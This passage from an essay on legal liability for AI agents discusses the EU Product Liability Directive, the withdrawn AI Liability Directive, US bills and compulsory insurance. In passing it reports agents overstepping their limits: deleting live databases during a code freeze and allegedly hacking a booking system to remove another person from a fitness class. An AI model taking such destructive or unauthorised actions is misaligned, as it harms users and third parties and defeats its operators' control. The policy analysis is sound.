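In the companion paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell argues that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulation falls short because the regulator knows too little, and liability falls short because some parties escape suit or cannot pay. For AI agents, a basic legal duty, such as keeping backups, could protect people from firms that could not pay damages, while liability would give better-informed firms a reason to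 do more.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU is about to strengthen liability for software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including cloud-based AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

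Manufacturers must pay for the damage their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. The same rule applies to makers of defective components, which for an agent could be the language model. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, its foreseeable uses, its instructions, the products it connects to and its ability to keep learning after sale. An agent that deleted a user's files after being told to change nothing would probably be defective. The test is harder to apply to an agent that deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 jobs, because it is less clear what people are entitled to expect of it.

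Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the provider's systems. Under the Directive, once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

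The presumption about safety rules makes liability depend partly on regulation. A job applicant injured by a high-risk recruitment agent might be able to cite a breach of the AI Act, but the Act sets hardly any safety requirements for an unlisted coding agent.

The type of loss is a greater obstacle for the shop. The Directive compensates only natural persons, so a company cannot claim. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. But it excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes, even if the data is also used privately. According to the preamble, the limit on data is meant to avoid too many lawsuits.

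The databases at Replit and PocketOS held business data, as did the shop's. The shop's customers are natural persons, but their balances were entries in the shop's business records, and the Directive does not cover purely financial loss. The customers would have to claim against the shop under their contracts, and the shop would have to rely on its own contract with the provider or on national law. The Directive does not cover the damage to Shambaugh's reputation either.

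A personal assistant that erased a family's only photographs is a much better fit. But the preamble says that lost data is not necessarily a financial loss if the owner can recover it free of charge, for example from a backup. Under the Directive, reversibility therefore matters only when a court works out the damages.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive would have covered some of what the Product Liability Directive leaves out by making negligence claims under national law easier to prove, including claims by companies. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

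The proposed AI Liability Directive would have given less help to people harmed by agents not listed in Annex III of the AI Act than to other victims, so the list would have influenced who could win compensation. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence only about high-risk systems. For other systems, they could have presumed a causal link only if they thought it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove one.

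The European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal in October 2026. Stanciuc reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable as makers of other products are, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That reply is weak for unlisted agents, because the Act places few requirements on them and provides no compensation to the people they harm. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that any new law would also face the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and supply a system.

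### The SAFE AI Act

Two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The word "unintended" would presumably let Hugging Face claim as a third party without the proof of intent that the main hacking laws require. The online shop's claim would be less certain because it is a customer, but the people who lost their gift-card balances might qualify.

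The draft combines liability with regulation rather than offering it as an alternative. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. This resembles Shavell's combination of the two, but the draft applies to developers of the most powerful models rather than to every company that sells an agent.

The text is a discussion draft for comment and is far from becoming law. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three current proposals on advanced AI and call its liability rules ambitious, but they note that one Republican backer does not guarantee passage. They mainly criticize the 18-month delay before most of its measures would start. When the sponsors published an outline in November, Celeste Maloy, the Republican among them, argued that companies should show they have "done their homework" before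 wide release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), which liability alone would not require.

Other proposals rely more on the courts. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

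Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer who publishes a model cannot control what people build with it, so liability for those uses could discourage publication. A company that must pay for every mistake by an accounting agent may prefer to run the accounting service itself so that it can limit what the agent does.

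### What damages can and cannot do

Liability can help prevent irreversible harm, even though money cannot restore what was destroyed, because the prospect of paying can change what a company does beforehand. If the shop expected to pay €120,000 for lost balances, it would have a reason to compare its test copy with the live database. But the deterrent works only if the payment matches the loss. A court can put a figure on a gift card but will struggle to do so for a family's photographs, and the Product Liability Directive leaves compensation for non-financial loss to national law. If damages for irreplaceable things are too low, companies will take too little care to protect them.

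Deleting data can also destroy the evidence of what people are owed. The shop's records showed how much each customer had on their card, and without those records a customer with no receipt may be unable to prove a balance of €40. Secure logs and off-site backups would solve this, but companies have to set them up before anything goes wrong. For liability to work, the law may therefore also need to require some precautions in advance.

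Responsibility is hard to trace when several companies contribute to a loss, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS's founder could each blame another for the deletion.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model product liability law that would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. A victim could then recover the whole loss from any one of them, and the companies would divide it according to how much each contributed to the harm. The model law would also void contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto other businesses.

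This protects victims well, but how the cost is divided afterwards also matters. If the model's developer paid for everything, Railway would have had little financial reason to add its 48-hour delay. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share. Lior also thinks courts can sometimes infer fault without examining the model, as they could if a self-driving car ran a red light. An agent that deletes a live database during a code freeze seems a similar case.

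Liability's main advantage over a list of high-risk uses is that it covers harms nobody anticipated. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. No legislator would have listed gym bookings as high-risk. The person who lost the place could in principle claim compensation, though few people would sue over such a small loss.

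### Compulsory insurance

To deal with firms that cannot pay damages, a legislator could require insurance, as most countries do for cars. The insurer would compensate victims even if the company that ran the agent went bankrupt.

Insurance could also restore the incentive to be careful. In the earlier example, better backups reduced the expected lasting loss from the shop's database agent by €77,760 a year. An insurer that covered the whole loss and charged a premium equal to the expected loss would lower that premium by the same amount. The shop would then benefit from the backups whether or not it could have paid the damages itself.

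Insurance works only if the insurer can check what the shop does. If it can't, careful and careless owners pay the same premium, and insurance weakens the incentive to be careful because the insurer pays for mistakes. Backups and permissions are fairly easy to inspect. Failure rates are harder to assess because providers publish little about them, so early premiums would involve a lot of guesswork.

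A compulsory insurance scheme would still need to define which agents it covers, but a broad definition would do less harm than it does under a rule that treats agents as high-risk by default. Complying with the high-risk rules costs about as much for a harmless agent as for a dangerous one, whereas the premium for a harmless agent can fall close to the cost of issuing the policy.

Very large losses are harder to insure, because many agents run on the same model and could fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a €1 million loss. If they fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely face more than twenty. If they would all fail together, for example because of a faulty model update, the average annual cost is still €10 million, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of owing €1 billion. Insurers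 would probably cap or exclude that risk, so compulsory insurance would need a public backstop for such losses or direct rules to prevent them.

Some owners would also ignore the insurance requirement, as some drivers do, and an anonymous operator like MJ Rathbun's would be hard to catch. Banks and cloud hosts could help by asking for proof of insurance before they let an agent make large payments or permanently delete data.
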